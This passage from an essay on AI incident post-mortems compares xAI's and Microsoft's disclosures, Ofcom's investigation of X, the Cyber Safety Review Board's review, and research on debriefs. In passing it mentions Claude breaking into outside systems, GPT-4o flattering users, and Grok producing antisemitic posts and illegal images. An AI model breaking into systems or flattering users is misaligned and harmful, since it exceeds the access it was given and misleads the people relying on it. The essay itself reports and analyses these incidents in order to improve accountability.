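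xAI doesn't appear to have published a post-mortem on the images like the one it wrote in July 2025. The British regulator Ofcom is conducting the nearest thing to one. Ofcom (2026) opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January and can fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. It has used its legal powers to collect evidence on how X assessed the risk of illegal content and handled users' complaints.

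Ofcom has already found that, in certain circumstances, X was showing pornography to accounts whose owners had not proved they were adults. This was unrelated to the original complaint, and X has since changed it. But by October, nine months into its investigation, Ofcom had not announced whether X had broken the law. It also couldn't investigate how the separate Grok app created illegal images, because of gaps in British law's coverage of chatbots, so it had to persuade SpaceXAI, as xAI is now called, to restrict the app voluntarily.

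### What an outside board found at Microsoft

A completed independent review shows how much more outsiders can learn when a company cooperates. In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read the e-mail of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. They used a stolen Microsoft key, secret data that let them pose as legitimate users. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) concludes that the breach "should never have occurred". The Board was a panel of officials and private experts that the US government set up in 2022 to investigate major cyber incidents. It gathered evidence from 20 organisations and individual experts, and Microsoft cooperated.

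Microsoft had published its own explanation on 6 September 2023. It wrote that the key had probably leaked through a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved when a program fails. Soon afterwards, its staff realised that they had never found a crash dump containing the key. Microsoft admitted this to the Board in November but regarded the errors as "not material". It corrected the post on 12 March 2024, after the Board had asked about it repeatedly. For six months, customers could believe that Microsoft knew how the thieves had got the key and had closed the gap. (Anthropic, by comparison, took about six weeks to withdraw its first explanation of why Claude had broken into outside systems.)

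The Board also examined decisions that an engineer's post-mortem might have left out. Companies regularly replace keys like the stolen one so that a stolen key soon stops working. Microsoft had been replacing its consumer account keys by hand, but stopped completely in 2021 because the process had contributed to a major outage. By 2023 it had not finished building an automated process, and it had no alert for old keys. The stolen key dated from 2016, and Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021. An ordinary review could have listed the old key as a cause and promised to replace keys more often. The Board also asked why Microsoft had left the work unfinished for two years, and concluded that the company had not made security enough of a priority.

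The Board could support that judgment by comparing Microsoft with Google, Amazon and Oracle, which described their own systems to the Board. It found that other cloud companies had safeguards that Microsoft lacked. Almost any company looks careless after a disaster, and the breach would have been weaker evidence of a bad culture if Microsoft's competitors had all made the same choices. Microsoft would have struggled to make this comparison itself, because competitors have little reason to explain their defences to it.

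Microsoft had told many victims about the breach by email or text message, but the Board learned from victims that some had taken the messages for spam. One congressman thought Microsoft's request to change his password looked fraudulent. A company reviewing only its own records would see that it had sent the warnings, but not that some recipients had distrusted them.

The Board called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate." Its main recommendations were for the chief executive and the board of directors, who it said should publish a plan with specific dates and hold senior leaders accountable for carrying it out. It also cited a 2002 e-mail in which Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman and chief software architect, told all staff to choose security whenever it conflicted with new features. The Board concluded that Microsoft had drifted away from this principle. Even a commitment that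 the chairman had sent to every employee did not protect the funding for replacing old keys two decades later.

Even this review had gaps. The Board never established how the hackers obtained the key, because Microsoft lacked the necessary logs. When the Board asked how Microsoft planned to correct its public explanation, the company said that answering would reveal confidential legal advice. The Board's report is dated seven months after the review was announced, whereas xAI explained the antisemitic posts within five days. Customers need a fast account from the company and can use a slower one from outsiders later, provided the company corrects its own account if it turns out to be wrong.

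Independent reviewers also depend on whoever appoints them. In January 2025, the US government dismissed the Board's members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into telephone companies. A former member told Axios that any successors would probably have to start over (*Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench*, 2025). One of the dismissed members said the Board had needed a few years to learn how to run its investigations.

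### Whether debriefs and exercises work

The best evidence that reviews help comes from studies of debriefs, in which people discuss what went well or badly in a recent task and plan what to change. The US Army has used them for decades. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli combined results from 46 samples, with a total of 2,136 people or teams. On average, those who held debriefs performed 0.67 standard deviations better than the comparison groups. Without three unusually large results, the difference was 0.54.

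Tannenbaum and Cerasoli describe this as an improvement of about 25%, which refers to percentile points, not to working 25% faster or making 25% fewer mistakes. An effect of 0.67 would move an average performer from the middle of the comparison group to about its 75th percentile, and an effect of 0.54 would move the same person to about the 71st. Either is a large gain for a discussion that lasted 18 minutes on average.

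There are several reasons to expect less from a company's post-mortems:

- Forty of the 46 samples used simulated tasks. The six from real work showed a somewhat smaller effect, of 0.56.
- Many studies did not assign people to debriefs at random, so some of the debriefed teams might have done better anyway.
- Studies that relied on subjective ratings found an effect of 1.07, against 0.58 for those with objective measures.
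- The studies measured how well people performed, and a company also needs to know whether an engineer in another department finished a promised repair.

The results can't settle the argument about blame either. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli counted a discussion as a debrief only if its purpose was to help people improve and not to punish them, so they had no punitive reviews for comparison. They found a much larger effect when an impartial person led the discussion (0.75) than when nobody did (0.25), but only two samples lacked such a leader.

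Evidence on emergency exercises is thinner. Most of the debriefs followed simulations, so they give some support to rehearsing an emergency and discussing it afterwards. They don't show how much the rehearsal would have achieved alone, or whether the benefit lasts until a real emergency months later. Public health agencies often review both exercises and real outbreaks, but *Getting the most from after action reviews to improve global health security* (2019) reports no known systematic research on whether this improves their preparedness. It cites a survey of 67 fire crews, in which crews that held reviews more often also thought their workplace took safety more seriously. This is only a correlation with the crews' opinions, and crews that already care about safety may hold more reviews.

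An AI developer has too few severe incidents to test whether debriefs help. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.54 standard deviations, it would need about 55 teams that held debriefs and 55 that did not. (The usual approximation for each group is 16 divided by the square of the effect.) At a few severe incidents a year, that would take decades. But the company can run drills far more often and measure, for example, how many minutes the on-call staff take to restore an earlier model. If that time doesn't fall over several drills, the debriefs probably aren't helping much.

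On balance, developers should hold a debrief after every serious incident and drill, because debriefs take little effort and the evidence for them is good enough. Nobody has shown that publishing a post-mortem makes the next incident less likely.

### What public post-mortems leave out

Companies choose which incidents to write about, and they often write about ones the public already knows about. Users had seen Grok's posts before xAI explained them, and they had complained about GPT-4o's flattery before OpenAI wrote about it. Anthropic's disclosure of its break-ins in July 2026 is an exception, because two of the victims had not noticed anything.

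This selection makes it risky to draw conclusions from published reviews. Suppose Marlow has 40 incidents in a year, of which its staff catch 30 and customers discover ten. Marlow publishes post-mortems on the ten that customers discovered and on two others that its engineers found interesting. A reader would calculate that customers discovered ten of 12 incidents, or 83%, when the true figure was 25%. Another company might publish only the incidents it handled well and look better than it is. Outsiders cannot tell which kind of company they are reading about. Likewise, a company that publishes more post-mortems than before might be having more incidents or being more honest about them.

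Near misses are the largest group of incidents missing from the public record. If a reviewer at xAI had stopped a harmful prompt change in June 2025, the company would have had little reason to announce it, even though it would have been good evidence that the new checks worked. Without such cases, outsiders see only the checks' failures.

Companies seldom report whether they completed their corrective actions. They normally publish a post-mortem while the work is still under way, as OpenAI did in August 2026, when it had promised parts of its new protocol but not yet put them in place. If a company publishes nothing further, readers can't tell whether it finished the work or dropped it.

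Ofcom has obtained a better commitment from X on a different problem. In May 2026, X promised to review reports of suspected terrorist and hate content within 24 hours on average, and at least 85% of them within 48 hours. X must send Ofcom figures every quarter for a year, and Ofcom compares them with its own tests. The first figures met these targets, but Ofcom remained concerned about how effectively X takes down illegal material, since a company can review a report quickly and still make the wrong decision.

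A developer could publish similar follow-ups without waiting for a regulator. Three months after a post-mortem, it would list each corrective action as finished, late or abandoned, and give the result of the test of completion. That result is worth including because it can show that a fix doesn't work. On 2 June, an engineer from another team at Marlow runs the withdrawn April update through the new medical tests, and it passes, which means the tests still miss the problem. The researchers had written questions about doses and side effects, but the thirteen users had announced a decision and wanted approval. The head of research gets three more weeks to write better questions.
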